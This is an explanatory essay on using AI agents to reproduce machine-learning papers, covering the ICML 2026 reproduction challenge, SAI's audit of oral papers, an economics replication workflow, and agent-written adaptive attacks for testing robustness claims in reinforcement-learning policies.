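In summer 2026, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv invited people to use AI agents to check every paper accepted at ICML that year. Under the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, an agent had to test each main claim separately and publish its commands, output and files in a logbook. If the paper's code or trained models were missing, the agent still had to attempt its own version. Another language model then judged every claim in the logbook.

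The results appear in a summary of a post by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks about 2,226 papers:

- For 51% of the papers, the judge confirmed at least one claim.
- For 266 papers, or 12%, it confirmed everything.
- For 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute.
- For 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results.

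The agents found real errors, including a faulty theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss from the one in its theory. They also made mistakes, and further review overturned some of their refutations. Short experiments missed counterexamples that appeared only after many steps. Short experiments would also be a problem when testing attacks on policies, because a learned attacker may need long training to find the victim's weak point.

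The scoring rules encouraged quantity. Hugging Face gave two points for fully confirming or refuting a claim and one point for a small-scale test. The first 750 applicants got only $20 of Hugging Face credit, so many participants had little computing power. According to figures posted in reply to ProCreations, the runner-up, the leading participant had 363 logbooks, about 19 for each day of the challenge.

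According to the same reply, the judge marked 405 claims as confirmed in one logbook and refuted in another. One of these was a mathematical statement covering values up to and including 2/3. One agent tested exactly 2/3 on networks of 60 widths and found that the statement failed there. Another agent tested four smaller values at three widths and found that it held. The second agent also saw a miss at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its conclusion. A "confirmed" verdict therefore depends on which test an agent chose to run, just as a high return under attack depends on which attacks someone chose to try.

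SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran a smaller audit that spent more on each paper. It used agents to check all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reruns. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and the cost was over $100,000 for 17 papers.

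*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same 34 and eight papers, but out of the 92 with at least five checkable claims. It describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong because a paper with 35% of its claims reproduced would be among them. The agents failed for many reasons. Some code lacked files or depended on outdated libraries, and four papers had used models that were no longer online. In a more serious case, a paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

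Economists have run a similar check on a larger scale. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an automated workflow to 4,452 published sets of code and data. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices, although a discrepancy need not change an article's conclusion. It also varied the analysis to see how sensitive the results were. A similar test of a robustness paper would change the attackers' seeds, settings and training algorithm.

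### Agents that attack a defence

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether a language model can write an attack that breaks a published defence of an image classifier. This is a more useful check of a robustness claim than rerunning the paper's own attack, which cannot show whether a better attack exists. The score is the attack's success rate, from 0% to 100%, so an agent gets credit for weakening a defence even if it does not break it completely.

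In this test, a defence has failed on an image if the altered version stays within the budget and the classifier mislabels it, regardless of how well the agent reasoned. The test also bears on Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They were thinking of a fixed program such as AutoAttack, whereas an agent can read the paper, notice that a defence rounds its inputs, and write an attack for that case.

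AutoAdvExBench covers only image classifiers, but the same approach would suit learned policies. An AI agent would receive the victim, the simulator and the budget, and would be scored on how far it lowered the victim's return. Training the attackers with SAC instead of PPO was the decisive step against the SA-PPO victim on Walker2d. An AI agent could try that change and a dozen others without anyone rewriting the code by hand.

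The computing costs are manageable for small simulated robots. If a rented processor core costs five cents an hour, the 2,328 attackers that Andam and colleagues used against one victim would cost about $70, and the same attack on 21 victims about $1,450. A table covering eight methods on three robots, with 21 victims for each combination, would cost around $35,000. Many groups could not afford that, but a conference or funding agency could. Testing large models or Go programs would cost far more.

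### When the release is incomplete or the claim is vague

A release often includes the final attacker but no record of the search that produced it. An agent can run its own search against the original victim, but finding only weaker attacks would be weak evidence against the published result. If the release also omits the victim, the agent has to train a new one and cannot test the published score directly.

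More computing cannot recover the number of attackers the original team tried, and without that number readers cannot tell whether a comparison between two attacks was fair. Agents that run the original experiments could routinely record every attempt. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. If a robustness paper had a similar ledger that included failed attackers, readers could count the attempts.

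Vague claims cause a different problem. An AI agent might be asked to check whether the SA-PPO agent from 2025 is "robust to observation attacks" on Walker2d. The SA-PPO agent kept more than 90% of its return against random noise and PPO-trained attackers, but collapsed against SAC-trained ones. An AI agent that stopped before trying SAC-trained attackers would reach the opposite verdict from one that tried them, and both would have valid data. Someone has to define the claim before an AI agent tests it, including the budget, the attacker's access and the lowest return that would still count as robust.

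Being able to rerun an experiment many times is more helpful when a claim is clear but a few details are missing. A paper might not specify whether ε applies to raw or normalised readings, whether the victim samples its actions or uses the mean action, or which version of Walker2d the team used. Two options for each detail give eight combinations. A person would probably try one, while an agent can run all eight. If only one combination reproduces the published score, the original team probably used it. If none does, the agent can rule out these three details as the sole explanation for the mismatch.
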